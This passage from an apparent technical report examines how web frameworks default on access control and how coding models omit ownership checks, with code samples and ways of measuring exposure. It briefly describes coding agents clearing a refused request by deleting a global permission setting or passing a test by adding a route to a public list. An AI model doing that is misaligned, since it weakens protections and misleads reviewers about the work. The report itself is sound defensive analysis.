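Requiring login stops anonymous access to all three private operations, but Bob can still do everything he could before. How much this helps depends on how people get accounts. If the company creates them by hand for customers it knows, the global setting shuts out most potential attackers. If anyone can sign up with an email address, a stranger can get an account with the same access as Bob's in about a minute.

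Setting `IsAuthenticated` globally also doesn't alert the author to the remaining problem. The only visible failure is on the price page, which returns an error to visitors, while Alice's and Bob's own screens work. That error prompts the author to decide whether to open the price page, which is the right fix, but nothing prompts a decision about who owns invoice 17. The reduction hypothesis therefore gives no reason to expect an ownership check here.

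In the third configuration, the filtered queryset blocks Bob's requests for invoice 17 before `IsOwner` runs. It would block them even under `AllowAny`, but an anonymous visitor's request would then cause a server error, because Django can't filter invoices by the placeholder object that represents an anonymous user. `IsOwner` becomes necessary when the queryset and the permission class need to apply different rules. If Alice gives her accountant read-only access to invoice 17, the queryset has to include shared invoices, and a permission class has to refuse the accountant's edits. `IsOwner` as written would refuse the accountant's reads too, so the author would have to rewrite it and would risk making it too permissive.

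### Overriding the global setting

The price page needs an exemption, and in DRF that is one line in its view:

```
permission_classes = [AllowAny]
```

An empty permission list has the same effect as `AllowAny`, although DRF's maintainers suggest writing `AllowAny` to make the intention explicit. A reviewer who searches only for `AllowAny` will miss views that use the empty list.

The same mechanism can remove protection from a view whose author meant to add some. A list on a view replaces the global list entirely. Suppose the project requires login everywhere, and a model tries to protect invoices further by adding this to the short version of the class:

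```
permission_classes = [IsOwner]
```

`IsOwner` doesn't define a view-level check, so it inherits one that allows every request, and the view no longer requires login. Anonymous users still can't read invoice 17 by number, because the object-level check refuses them, but that check doesn't run on lists. An anonymous user who requests the list gets every invoice in the system, which the global setting had prevented. With `IsOwnerOrReadOnly` instead, anonymous users could also read individual invoices. The third configuration therefore repeats `IsAuthenticated` in its own permission list.

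A request must pass every permission class in a list, so adding a class to an existing list can only narrow access, whereas adding a permissive policy in Postgres can widen it. But DRF also lets developers combine classes with "or", written as a vertical bar. `[IsAuthenticated, IsOwner]` requires a login and ownership, while `[IsAuthenticated | IsOwner]` accepts either, so a logged-in user who isn't the owner gets in.

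An agent whose test request is refused can clear the error in several ways. It can log in for the test, exempt the one view that should be public, exempt a view that shouldn't be, or delete the global permission setting and return the whole API to `AllowAny`. The status code may not help it choose. If the project lists Django's session authentication first, DRF returns 403 both to visitors who haven't logged in and to logged-in users who lack permission. With some other authentication methods, visitors who haven't logged in get 401.

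### Plain Django views and LoginRequiredMiddleware

Suppose the invoicing app also offers each invoice as a PDF. Since a PDF isn't JSON, the developer may well write that handler as a plain Django view. DRF's settings don't apply to plain Django views, so unless the view has its own check, it will send invoice 17 to anyone who requests it, even if the API uses the third configuration.

Django 5.1 introduced a default for such views. `LoginRequiredMiddleware` is a component that runs before the view and, as described in Django's *Middleware*, redirects every request without a login to the login page. Developers exempt a view with a decorator, a line placed directly above the function:

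```
@login_not_required
def prices(request):
    ...
```

The login page also needs an exemption, or visitors will be redirected endlessly. The middleware doesn't check ownership, so one logged-in user can still download another user's PDF.

Like DRF's restrictive setting, this middleware is off until a developer adds it to the project's `MIDDLEWARE` list. In a mailing-list exchange with אורי (2024), *Django 5.1*, another participant thought it highly unlikely that Django would ever turn it on by default, because people would be upset to find their sites behind a login page after an upgrade. Supabase handled a similar problem with its automatic grants by leaving existing tables unchanged. Django could in principle do the same by adding the middleware only to newly generated projects.

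The middleware doesn't cover DRF's views. In announcing version 3.16, Django REST framework (2025) stated that API views would not honour it, because developers can configure equivalent behaviour in DRF itself. A project that wants login everywhere needs both settings:

| Setting | Plain Django views | API views in DRF |
|---|---|---|
| `LoginRequiredMiddleware` only | Login required | Open, unless the view has its own rule |
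| Global `IsAuthenticated` only | Open, unless the view has its own rule | Login required |
| Both | Login required | Login required |

`LoginRequiredMiddleware` doesn't protect the invoices in the API, although somebody who sees it in the settings file could reasonably conclude that the whole application requires login. The announcement could also mislead developers, because it names `DEFAULT_AUTHENTICATION_CLASSES` as the equivalent setting. That setting determines how DRF identifies callers, but refusing callers who present no credentials requires `DEFAULT_PERMISSION_CLASSES`. Earlier versions of DRF had no special treatment for the middleware, so a project that relied on it alone to guard an API would probably have lost that protection on upgrading to 3.16. OWASP's advice to configure access explicitly, in case a later version changes a default, applies here.

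The middleware also requires a login for some views that have to stay open. For example, a payment company may notify the invoicing app of each payment by calling a webhook, a web address in the app. The payment company has no account there, so the middleware redirects its calls to the login page. In *Guidance on `login_not_required` for third-party views*, a forum thread, the maintainer of a package with such webhooks reported this failure and asked who should fix it. If the package exempts its own views, they work immediately, but the project's owner can't find these open addresses by searching the project's own code. If the owner has to add the exemptions, they need to know which views require them.

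The decorator is awkward for the owner to use because the views are in someone else's package. In the feature request *Add a LOGIN_REQUIRED_URLS_EXCEPTIONS for LoginRequiredMiddleware*, levimoore asked for a setting listing exempt addresses and described the workaround of writing a modified version of the middleware. Django's maintainers declined the request. Teams that use such packages may therefore write their own exemption logic, and a mistake in it could let people reach more than one view without logging in.

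### What tests of models show about these settings

No published test appears to compare the DRF code that models write with and without a restrictive global permission setting. *BAXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of model-written backends, includes Django, but its tasks start from an empty project and don't vary DRF's permissions.

The closest evidence on what a login requirement leaves unprotected comes from JavaScript applications. For Datadog's *Putting models to the secure coding test* (2026), a researcher at the monitoring and security company asked three coding agents, running Sonnet 5, Composer 2.5 and GPT 5.5, to build a small document portal with logins, file uploads, search and comments. Each agent built it once in its normal mode and once in a mode where it planned first. All six applications had a login system, but a logged-in user could still open other users' documents, as Bob can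 under global `IsAuthenticated`. At least two of the applications did check authorization before deleting a document, so the models that built them could evidently write such a check but left it out of the routes for reading documents. That looks more like a specification failure than a lack of ability.

The six-out-of-six result is weaker than it sounds. The prompt didn't include a requirement that documents be private, and a portal where users search and comment on documents could plausibly be shared, in which case open read access would be correct. Also, a language model did the code review that found the flaws, and each agent was run only once in each mode.

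*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) reports a similar gap in code from recent Claude models. In sixteen programs written from a neutral prompt, the researchers found two endpoints that exposed other users' files and personal data. Their first checklist had passed both. They concluded that the choice of model mattered least of the factors they measured, and that the way to fix the problem was to change the prompt. Prompt instructions differ from a framework setting, so this doesn't establish what DRF's setting would do.

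A direct test would be easy to run. A model would add the invoice API to two copies of a Django project that differ only in the global permission setting. The tester would have to check the settings file afterwards as well as the responses, because the model can delete the setting, and would also have to test plain Django views such as the PDF download. Judging from how DRF works, the setting should sharply reduce what visitors can reach but make little difference to what Bob can reach. It could even open a few views to visitors, if models add `[IsOwner]` to a view and accidentally drop the login requirement.

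## How route middleware and policy engines enforce a default

Most web frameworks let developers put one check in front of many handlers, as Django's `LoginRequiredMiddleware` does. Middleware is code that runs before a request's handler, and it can identify the caller, refuse the request or pass it on. Developers can attach an authorization check to each route that needs one, but any route without one is then open. They can instead put a single check in front of every route and list the public exceptions, which keeps a route they overlooked closed to visitors.

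OWASP recommends technology that developers can configure once for the whole application, such as the gate, because an attacker needs only one missed check. Suppose the invoicing app grows to 40 routes, of which 36 are private, and its author forgets the per-route check 2% of the time. If these lapses are independent, the chance that at least one private route is open is 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%. With a gate, the author instead has to exempt the four public routes correctly. A model may well repeat one lapse across similar handlers, in which case its mistakes wouldn't be independent. At the same 2% rate, more of its apps would then have no gaps, but those with gaps would tend to have several.

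### Order and paths in Express

Express is a minimal framework for web servers written in JavaScript. Express' *Using middleware* describes an application as a series of function calls. Each function receives the request, the response and a function called `next`. It either ends the request by sending a response or calls `next()` to pass control on. A login gate can be this short, assuming that earlier middleware has already identified the caller and stored the result in `req.user`:

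```
function requireLogin(req, res, next) {
  if (!req.user) return res.sendStatus(401);
  next();
}
```

Without `return`, the function would send the refusal and then call `next()` anyway, so the handler would still run. A visitor who tried to edit invoice 17 would see an error, but the edit would go through. Forgetting `next()` is less dangerous, because every request from a logged-in customer would hang and somebody would notice.

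Here is the gate in the invoicing app, with a PDF download that an agent added later:

```
app.get('/prices', showPrices);
app.get('/invoices/:id/pdf', sendPdf);

app.use(requireLogin);   // the gate

app.get('/invoices', listInvoices);
app.get('/invoices/:id', readInvoice);
app.put('/invoices/:id', editInvoice);
```

Any visitor can download invoice 17 as a PDF. Mastering JS's *The `app.use()` Function in Express* explains that Express keeps middleware and route handlers in one stack and runs them in the order the code added them. The price page and the PDF route are both public because their lines come before the gate. Since an exemption depends only on a route's position in the file, an agent can create one by adding a route in the wrong place, and a reviewer can't search for it as they could search for `AllowAny`.

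Order also decides which of two handlers for the same path runs. The Express guide shows a second handler that never runs because the first one ends the request. If an agent adds a protected version of a route below the unprotected version, the unprotected version keeps responding, and no error appears.

A developer can also limit the login check to part of the site with `app.use('/api', requireLogin)`. Express then runs it only for addresses that begin with `/api`, so an invoice at `/api/invoices/17` requires a login but a spreadsheet of all invoices at `/exports/invoices` doesn't. Express strips the prefix from the address before it calls `requireLogin`, so a list of public addresses inside that function has to contain `/prices`, not `/api/prices`. If the developer lists `/api/prices` by mistake, the price page still requires a login.

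The Express guide demonstrates how to leave a router (a group of routes with its own middleware) with an example that would be unsafe to copy as a login check. The router handles a request only if it includes an `x-auth` header. Otherwise the middleware leaves the router, and a separate function after it sends the refusal. If someone reuses the router without that function, requests without the header continue to any later routes. The example also accepts any value in the header, so a model that reproduced it to protect invoices would let in anyone who sent the header.

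### What happens to a route with no access rule

If an agent adds a route for reading a payment, `/payments/9`, and writes nothing about access, the result depends on the framework and on whether somebody has configured a gate. Besides Express, the table covers Spring Security, the usual security library for Java's Spring framework; ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's web framework; NestJS, a larger framework for JavaScript and TypeScript servers; and version 8 of Ruby on Rails.

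| System | New route as shipped | Gate a project can add | New route behind the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express | Open | `app.use(requireLogin)` | Login required, if its line comes after the gate |
| Spring Security | Login required | `anyRequest().denyAll()` | Closed to everyone |
| ASP.NET Core | Open | Fallback policy | Login required |
| NestJS | Open | Global guard | Depends on how the guard treats routes with no rule |
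| Rails 8 | Open | Authentication generator | Login required |

Only Spring Security requires a login before anyone has configured it. None of the five checks whether the payment belongs to the caller.

**Spring Security.** According to Spring Security's *Authorize HttpServletRequests*, which describes the 6.x versions, developers who configure the library themselves need to declare their own rules. For the invoicing app, they could write:

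```
.requestMatchers("/prices").permitAll()
.requestMatchers("/refunds/**").hasRole("STAFF")
.requestMatchers("/invoices/**").authenticated()
.anyRequest().denyAll()
```

The last line applies to every address that the earlier lines don't match, so the new payments route refuses Alice too. The author discovers this when they first test the page and has to write a rule for the route. If the last line were `anyRequest().authenticated()`, the page would immediately work for Alice, but also for Bob, and nothing would prompt the author to think about access. Spring Security recommends `denyAll` for people who might forget to update their rules. However, `denyAll` can't ensure that the new rule is strict enough, and the shortest rule that makes the page work for Alice is `authenticated()`.

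Spring Security applies only the first rule that matches. If a staff-only rule for `/invoices/export` comes after the general rule for `/invoices/**`, it never takes effect, and every customer can use the export. Developers can also restrict a block of rules to addresses under `/api/`. Inside that block, `anyRequest()` covers only those addresses, although a reader could easily think it covers the whole application.

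ASP.NET Core has two settings with easily confused names. According to the comments in *AuthorizationOptions.cs*, `DefaultPolicy` requires a login but applies only to routes that already ask for authorization, for example through an `[Authorize]` label with no further details. `FallbackPolicy` covers routes with no label and is empty by default. A developer who reads that the default policy requires a login could wrongly assume that a new payments route is protected. If the project sets a fallback policy that requires a login, an unlabelled route returns a 401 error to visitors who are not logged in, as fhidev's *Require authentication by default in .NET Core* describes.

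Adding an authorization rule to a route can also weaken its protection. Microsoft's *AuthorizationBuilder.SetFallbackPolicy(AuthorizationPolicy) Method* specifies that the fallback policy does not apply to a route that has any authorization data of its own. Suppose the fallback requires a login and a confirmed email address. If an agent adds a plain `[Authorize]` to the payments route as a precaution, the framework applies `DefaultPolicy` instead, and the email requirement no longer applies. Permission lists on individual views in Django REST framework have the same problem.

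NestJS developers usually put authorization in guards, which run after middleware. NestJS's *Guards* calls middleware "context-blind" because it has no information about which handler will run next. A guard has that information, so it can read labels on the handler. But DigitalOcean's *Understanding Guards in NestJS* points out that a guard protects nothing until the developer binds it to a method, a group of handlers or the whole application.

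Even a global guard may be default-allow. The official guide builds one that compares the caller's roles with the roles listed on the handler. In simplified form, it begins:

```
const roles = rolesListedOn(handler);
if (!roles) return true;
```

The payments route lists no roles, so the guard lets everyone through. Changing `true` to `false` would make the guard deny by default, and the price page would then need an exemption. CodeSignal's *Securing Endpoints with JWT Guards* uses a `@Public()` label for the exemption, which developers must define themselves and make their guard check for. Nest Auth's *Guards*, the documentation for a third-party login library, suggests that most apps label individual protected routes instead of using a global guard, which leaves all other routes open. In an application that receives both web requests and messages from other services, global guards added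 with `useGlobalGuards()` don't cover the message handlers by default.

Since version 8.0, Rails has included a command that generates a login system. New routes are open until somebody runs it. Rails groups related handlers, called actions, into classes called controllers. Ruby on Rails' *Securing Rails Applications* lists the files the command changes, including `ApplicationController`, from which an application's other controllers normally inherit. The generated code runs a login check before every action in those controllers. The line `allow_unauthenticated_access` exempts a whole controller. Evil Martians' *Allowing Unauthenticated Access* adds `only: %i[ index show ]` to that line to open only the two pages that guests need in a shop. If the price page shares a controller with the form for editing prices and the developer leaves out the restriction, visitors can change the prices.

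Some exemptions are correct even for sensitive operations. The official Rails tutorial lets visitors open the unsubscribe page without logging in, but the page finds the subscription through a token in an emailed link, which acts as the authorization check. A list of public routes is therefore only a list of places to inspect, some of which will have their own checks.

The same tutorial also shows how a login requirement can lose much of its value even when the login check is unchanged and works as designed. The generator creates no sign-up page, so at first the shop's owner has to create each account by hand, and anyone who can log in may edit products. The tutorial later adds a sign-up page and, several steps after that, restricts product editing to administrators. Between those steps, any stranger can register and edit the products. A person following the tutorial will reach that restriction,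 but a model told only to add a sign-up page could stop before adding it.

### Policy engines

A policy engine separates the rules from the handlers. The application sends it a description of who is making the request, which action they want to perform and which object it concerns, and the engine returns a decision. Open Policy Agent is a widely used open-source engine, and Cedar is a policy language and engine from Amazon. In Cedar, the rule for reading invoices could be:

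```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"readInvoice",
  resource
) when { resource.owner == principal };
```

When Bob asks for invoice 17, the handler sends Cedar the principal (Bob, the user making the request), the action `readInvoice`, and the invoice with its owner. No rule permits the request, so Cedar refuses it. With Open Policy Agent, the policy author chooses the default answer. If they don't set one and no rule applies, the engine returns no decision, and the application has to treat that as a refusal.

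An omission can still occur in two places. A handler may never call the engine, in which case even strict rules have no effect on it. Or the rule may be too broad. If the last line of the Cedar rule is missing everything from `when` onwards, the rule is still valid but lets Bob read every invoice. Models often drop such conditions when they write policies, as in the nurse example. The engine also depends on the facts it receives. If the handler wrongly describes invoice 17 as belonging to the caller, the engine will give Bob access even though the rule is correct. Yang and colleagues' business-intelligence product failed in much the same way.

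A gate can guarantee a call to the policy engine. Spring Security's documentation shows a configuration that sends every request to Open Policy Agent before any handler runs, so an agent can add a route without remembering to add the call. But when Bob asks to read `/invoices/17`, the gate runs before the application has fetched the invoice. It can send the engine Bob's identity and the request, but not the invoice's owner, unless somebody writes extra code to look up the owner or gives the engine a copy of the ownership data. A call from inside the handler can include the owner because the handler has already fetched the invoice, but the handler's author may forget to make the call.

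### Forced declaration with Pundit

Pundit is an authorization library for Ruby, most often used with Rails. It can raise an error when a handler forgets to ask for a decision. A developer writes the rules in a policy class and calls `authorize` in each action:

```
class InvoicePolicy < ApplicationPolicy
  def show?
    record.owner == user
  end
end

class InvoicesController < ApplicationController
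  after_action :verify_authorized

  def show
    @invoice = authorize Invoice.find(params[:id])
  end
end
```

The `verify_authorized` line runs after each action and raises an error if the action never called `authorize`. The error appears even when Alice opens her own invoice, so an ordinary test of the feature will reveal the omission. A login gate's error disappears once the tester logs in, so it does not reveal a missing ownership check. Forced declaration therefore fits the reduction hypothesis better than a login gate does.

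Varvet's *Pundit*, the official introduction from the company that maintains the library, warns that the check for a missing `authorize` call is a development aid, not a safeguard. The check runs after the action. If Bob reads invoice 17 through a handler with no `authorize` call, Rails replaces the response with an error before sending it. If he edits the invoice, the handler has already saved the change by the time the check runs. Developers also have to enable the check themselves.

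The check records only whether the call took place:

| What the action does | Does `verify_authorized` raise an error? | Can Bob read invoice 17? |
|---|---|---|
| Never calls `authorize` | Yes | No, he gets the error |
| Authorizes invoice 17 with the policy above | No | No |
| Authorizes invoice 17 with a policy that always returns true | No | Yes |
| Authorizes invoice 30, then returns invoice 17 | No | Yes, if he owns invoice 30 |
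| Calls `skip_authorization` | No | Yes, unless other code stops him |

In Varvet's source code for Pundit, calling `skip_authorization` satisfies the `verify_authorized` check. That call doesn't prove a fault, however, because Pundit also offers scopes, which limit a query to the records a user may see. An action that looks for invoice 17 only among the caller's own invoices is safe but would still fail `verify_authorized`, so its developer could reasonably skip the check.

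Lists have a separate check, `verify_policy_scoped`, which raises an error if the action never used a scope. Varvet's example applies it to the standard list action, `index`, and uses `verify_authorized` for everything else. If an agent adds a list of overdue invoices under a different name, it can satisfy `verify_authorized` by calling `authorize Invoice`, which specifies the type of record but no particular invoice. If the policy only checks that the user is logged in, Bob would then see everyone's overdue invoices.

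Some tools stop the program before any data leaves the server. GraphQL-Ruby is a library for APIs that let the client choose which fields to fetch. With its *Pundit Integration*, a query for a list crashes if nobody has written a scope for that type of record. The requirement applies to the record type rather than the action, so it also covers list actions with custom names. A developer can still write a scope that returns every record.

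With all of these tools, an author has to write code to get past the error, such as a policy that returns true or a call to `skip_authorization`. A reviewer can search for that code, but a missing check in an Express app with no gate leaves no text to find.

### Checking ownership at the gate

A global gate normally has the caller's identity and the address of the request, but the address of invoice 17 doesn't include its owner, so the gate doesn't block Bob's access. This is the main objection to relying on gates. Developers can partly overcome it by putting more information in the address or having the gate fetch the record.

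Spring Security can compare part of a URL with the caller's username. If Alice's invoices are under `/customers/alice/invoices`, one rule can deny Bob access to everything there. But suppose invoice 17 is Alice's and Bob requests `/customers/bob/invoices/17`. The rule allows the request because the URL contains his name, and if the handler looks up the invoice by number alone, it returns Alice's invoice. The handler still has to check that the invoice belongs to the customer named in the URL.

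In Express, a gate can fetch the invoice itself:

```
app.use('/invoices/:id', async (req, res, next) => {
  const invoice = await findInvoice(req.params.id);
  if (!invoice || invoice.ownerId !== req.user.id)
    return res.sendStatus(404);
  req.invoice = invoice;
  next();
});
```

If this code comes after the login gate and before the invoice routes, it protects reading, editing and the PDF download. It also covers any route that an agent later adds below it under the same address, such as `/invoices/17/history`. This makes object-level checks the default, with one rule per type of record instead of one per route. Handlers should use `req.invoice` instead of fetching the record again, because a second fetch could return a different record.

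The protection still depends on the address. It doesn't filter the list at `/invoices`, and it doesn't run if Bob sends a request to `/reminders` with the number 17 in the body. A row-level security policy in Postgres would cover both, provided the application's database role isn't exempt from it. If Alice gives her accountant read-only access, the gate also has to distinguish reads from edits, which makes it a small policy engine.

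A gate is still useful despite these limits, but it should be combined with ownership checks. The gate covers routes where an author forgot authorization entirely, while a check near the data keeps Alice from accessing Bob's data. OWASP similarly advises against relying on any single framework or control for access.

### Setting the default explicitly

Upgrading a framework can change the behaviour of a project that relies on the framework's defaults. A Java server sometimes passes a request on internally, for example to an error page after a failure. In Spring Security 5.7, the authorization filter didn't apply to those error pages by default. Version 6.0 extended it to every kind of internal hand-over. The new default was stricter, but it could break the error pages of a project that ended its rules with `denyAll`, and a developer or agent might respond by loosening the rules for more than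 the error page. The change to API views in Django REST framework 3.16 made the default less strict for projects that relied on Django's middleware.

OWASP's advice to configure denial explicitly guards against such changes. Express, ASP.NET Core, NestJS and Rails apply no access check unless the developer configures one. Spring Security already requires authentication for every request by default, so writing `anyRequest().authenticated()` changes nothing at first. But it puts the rule in the project's own code, where an upgrade won't silently replace it and a coding agent that reads the configuration will find it.

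OWASP also tells developers to test the configuration instead of assuming it works. For a global gate, a test can send an unauthenticated request to every registered route and fail if any route outside a short public list responds normally. That test would catch the PDF route above the Express gate and the export outside `/api`. An agent could make the test pass by adding the route to the public list, but the addition would appear as a separate line in the code review. Catching Bob's access requires a separate test that sends requests from a second customer's account.

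## How a missing check is counted

Logging in as Bob and requesting invoice 17 tests one operation. An omission rate combines many such results, and the same results can produce very different percentages depending on the unit counted, the detector and which apps the tester leaves out.

### Rates per operation and per app

Call an operation exposed if it needs a restriction but has no effective one. Testers can then count in two ways:

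```
rate per operation = exposed operations
                     / operations that need a restriction

rate per app       = apps with at least one exposed operation
                     / apps with any operation that needs a restriction
```

If ten operations in an app need an authorization check and only the PDF download lacks one, the rate of missing checks is 10% by operation and 100% by app. Someone deciding whether to publish the app needs the per-app rate, because one open download can leak every invoice. The per-operation rate is more useful for studying how often a model omits a check.

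The rate of missing checks per operation doesn't determine the rate per app, or vice versa. If 100 apps have ten operations each and 100 of those 1,000 operations are exposed, the rate per operation is 10%. The rate per app is also 10% if the exposed operations are all in ten completely unprotected apps, but it is 100% if every app has one. A missing global setting tends to expose many operations in one app, while lapses in individual handlers are more scattered. A framework that replaced per-route checks with one global switch could therefore lower the rate per app while raising the rate per operation.

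The price page needs no restriction, so it doesn't belong in either denominator. Including public pages would lower the rate per operation without making any invoice safer. Someone also has to decide which operations are private, and the task may not make that clear, as with the document portal in Datadog's test.

The rate also depends on who sends the request. If the invoicing app requires a login everywhere but never checks ownership, the rate per operation is 0% for logged-out visitors and 100% for other customers, so a tester needs to report the two separately.

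When a test mixes several types of case, the overall rate is a weighted average:

```
R = Σ wᵢ rᵢ
```

The overall omission rate is Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of cases that are of type i and rᵢ is the omission rate within that type. Suppose a model leaves 5% of "list my records" operations and 30% of "read record by number" operations exposed. In a test where 80% of the operations are lists and the rest are reads, its overall rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. If only 20% are lists, the same model's rate is 25%. Comparing two models or two defaults therefore requires either the same mix of cases or a separate rate for each type.

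### What static rules report and miss

Static analysis examines source code without running it. A simple static rule looks for an authorization check on or in each handler and reports the handlers that have none. CodeQL's *Missing function level access control* describes such a rule for sensitive actions, such as editing and deleting, in C# web applications. CodeQL rates the rule's precision as medium. One example on the page marks an `Edit` action with no label as bad and a `Delete` action labelled `[Authorize]` as good. But a plain `[Authorize]` normally requires only a login, so if the records were invoices, Bob could delete Alice's through the `Delete` action. The rule covers only function-level checks, as its name indicates, so a researcher who used it to measure missing ownership checks would count too few.

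A global default causes the opposite error. In *New Hot Spot Rule*, Corniel asked Sonar, which makes code scanners, for a rule that would flag every ASP.NET Core handler without an explicit access label. A Sonar employee replied that the company had already considered and dropped the idea, because developers secure their code in so many ways that the rule could give users too many false alarms. Corniel answered that every report would be correct in a project where routes are open by default and wrong in one that requires a login by default.

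A rule that flags every route without its own label can be wrong in the open project, where an unlabelled price page may be public on purpose. The rule also creates a serious problem for anyone comparing defaults. In the 40-route invoicing app with a working login gate, it would flag all 36 private routes if none had its own label. The measured share of private operations open to visitors would then be 100% when the true share is 0%, and the protective default would look useless.

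Checks that a handler inherits can cause the same mistake. In a Veracode forum thread, *why are there cwe285 findings in a static scan*, a user reports that a scan flagged controllers whose `[Authorize]` label came from a shared base class. The scan also listed the base class 86 times for a single line of code. Dividing findings by handlers would give a meaningless rate here, because many findings can refer to the same line.

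Static rules also miss policies that permit everything, such as `using (true)` on the invoices table. A rule could flag every always-true policy, but it would also flag the price table, where the same policy is correct.

These errors could easily reverse a comparison. Under a login gate, a handler-based rule counts protected routes as omissions. It also misses omissions that have moved into a permissive policy, so the number of omissions would appear to fall when they had only moved.

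### What a live probe has to compare

A live probe sends requests to the running app as an anonymous visitor, as Alice (the owner) and as Bob. The result doesn't depend on which file contains the check, or on whether the check is in a handler, a gate or the database. Alice's request serves as a control. If she can't read invoice 17 either, Bob's failure to read it doesn't show that the app distinguishes between them, because the record may not exist or the feature may be broken for everyone.

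Under row-level security, the HTTP status code is not enough to judge a response, even though 200 means success and codes from 400 upwards mean an error. Supabase's Data API runs on PostgREST, a server that turns a Postgres database into a web interface. According to PostgREST's *Resource Representation*, a request that finds no rows, such as Bob's blocked request for invoice 17, usually receives status 200 and an empty list. A missing grant does produce an error, which PostgREST's *Errors* lists as 403 for a logged-in user and 401 for a visitor.

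Other protections refuse in other ways. All the responses below are correct refusals, but a probe that looks only at status codes would misjudge two of them:

| What stops the request | Response | Conclusion from the status code alone |
|---|---|---|
| RLS policy, ordinary read | 200 with an empty list | Exposed, wrongly |
| RLS policy, request for a single object | 406 | Refused |
| Missing grant | 401 or 403 | Refused |
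| Filtered queryset in Django REST framework | 404 | Refused |
| Django's `LoginRequiredMiddleware` | Redirect to the login page | Exposed, wrongly, if the probe follows the redirect and the page returns 200 |

Status codes can also hide an exposure. A PostgREST client can ask for a single object instead of a list, and the server then returns 406 if it finds no rows or more than one. If RLS is off and Bob requests the whole invoices table as a single object, he gets a 406 because there is more than one invoice. A probe would record a refusal, although the same request for a list would return every invoice.

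The probe therefore has to compare data. Before the test, the tester puts a known invoice in Alice's account and confirms that she can read it. If Bob's request returns the invoice's contents, the operation is exposed. Without that known record, an empty list is ambiguous. Supabase's *Why is my select returning an empty data array* lists a missing policy, a policy the caller doesn't satisfy, and a filter that matches no rows as possible causes. The table may also be empty.

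For a write, the tester has to read the record again as Alice, because the application may refuse an edit without returning an error. *BACFuzz* (2025) describes a tool that instead sends forbidden requests and monitors the SQL the application sends to its database. In 20 PHP applications, it found 16 of 17 known access-control flaws and 26 new ones. It detects violations through queries that change data, so it would be well suited to catching Bob's edit of invoice 17, but it has difficulty confirming that a page displayed data the user shouldn't have seen, such as that invoice. It also missed flaws that appear only after an earlier step, such as creating a record or switching on a feature.

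A live probe tests only the routes it has been given or has found, and only the relationships that exist among its test accounts. For tables that users share, Supabase recommends testing a member who isn't the owner as well as someone who isn't a member. If Alice gives her accountant read-only access to an invoice, testing with Bob's account won't show whether the accountant can edit it. The probe will also miss a flaw that affects only people who belong to two companies if every test account belongs to just one.

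### Using a model as the detector

A language model can read the handler, the database definitions and the rest of the application, and infer that invoices are private. Duarte and colleagues measured how well this works. Their system, ABSENTIA, maps the application's routes and the code behind each one, then assigns each route to an agent. The agent writes down what the route should guarantee, finds the code that should enforce it, and tries to describe a request that the code would accept but that would violate the guarantee.

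The researchers tested the detector on BAC-Bench, their collection of 30 disclosed access-control flaws from 25 open-source applications with a median of 220 routes. Each flaw comes with the code before and after the fix, so a detector can also lose credit for reporting a flaw that has been fixed.

| Detector | Flaws found, out of 30 | Found before the fix and not reported after it |
|---|---|---|
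| CodeQL | 0 | 0 |
| Semgrep | 0 | 0 |
| Agent with the same model as ABSENTIA but no route map | 3 | 3 |
| ABSENTIA | 19 | 17 |

Semgrep, a widely used static analyzer, produced 6,398 findings on the vulnerable versions. Only 66 were at the location of a flaw, and none described the flaw there. The unstructured agent had a limit of 200 turns but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it treated the audit as finished. Having agents check the code route by route raised the number of flaws found from 3 to 18, even without the step of writing down guarantees. This is good evidence that incomplete coverage limited the agent more than the model's ability to recognize a flaw did.

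Along with the improvement, ABSENTIA produced far more reports, about 77 per flaw tested compared with the unstructured agent's six. A second model confirmed 51% of a sample of ABSENTIA's findings. A human reviewer who checked some of these judgments blind confirmed 42% of the ABSENTIA findings in that group, while the model had confirmed 50% of them. Somewhat more than half of ABSENTIA's reports may therefore be false alarms.

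Finding 19 of 30 known flaws is a recall of 63%, which is the share of real flaws that a detector finds. It isn't an omission rate, because the benchmark contains only code with a known flaw. Precision, the share of reports that are correct, isn't an omission rate either. With both figures, though, a researcher can roughly correct a raw count:

```
estimated exposed operations = reports × precision / recall
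```

If a detector flags 100 of 1,000 private operations, once each, the raw rate is 10%. With the model's precision of 51% and a recall of 63%, the estimate is about 81 exposed operations, or 8.1%. With the human reviewer's precision of 42% and the same recall, it is about 6.6%. Both estimates assume that the detector performs as well on the new code as on the benchmark, which nobody has established for small, model-written apps.

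ABSENTIA's misses also complicate counting. In three of the 11 cases it missed, the vulnerable route never entered the map, so a researcher who used the map to count an app's operations would leave that route out of both the numerator and the denominator. In the other eight, an agent had the route but didn't report the flaw. Results varied across five runs on eight benchmark cases with fewer than 100 routes each. A single run found 68% of the flaws on average, but only half turned up in all five.

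### What executable tests add

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, built a different benchmark that is also called BAC-Bench, with 46 flaws from six applications. They gave models a description of each flaw and asked for a repair. They then tested the repair by running the application and attacking it, whereas Duarte and colleagues used a model to judge whether a report matched a known flaw.

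They define two kinds of error. Let P(q) be the answer that the intended policy gives to a request q, and let P_impl(q) be the answer that the code gives:

```
under-restriction: P(q) = deny    and  P_impl(q) = allow
over-restriction:  P(q) = allow   and  P_impl(q) = deny
```

Letting Bob read invoice 17 is under-restriction, and blocking Alice from reading it is over-restriction. An omission rate counts only under-restriction, so it doesn't measure how often a default-deny framework blocks Alice.

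Each flaw in the repair benchmark has an exploit test and a functional test. For forbidden reads, the exploit test puts a unique, unguessable string in the victim's record and looks for it in the response the attacker receives. For forbidden writes, it inspects the database and then reads the record again through the application. Checking the data itself avoids the problem with status codes. The functional test checks that a user who should have access still does. Tests that change data restore it afterwards so that one test can't alter the result of the next.

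Across all the models and set-ups, 2,735 patches could be applied and, where necessary, compiled. Their results were:

| Exploit | Legitimate use | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Works | 1,925 |
| Succeeds | Works | 588 |
| Blocked | Broken | 169 |
| Succeeds | Broken | 53 |

Of these patches, 2,513 passed the functional tests, but 588 of those (23%) left the flaw open. The exploit tests passed 2,094, but 169 of those (8%) locked out someone who should have had access. The models were repairing a known flaw, so the 23% doesn't estimate how often they omit a check in new code. It does show that a working feature is poor evidence that access is restricted, even when restricting access is the whole task.

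The maintainers' official patches had similar problems, and five of the 46 failed at least one test. One, for the medical-records system OpenEMR, stopped patients from opening other people's appointments but could also lock them out of the first appointment in their own list, a fault that remained for nearly two years.

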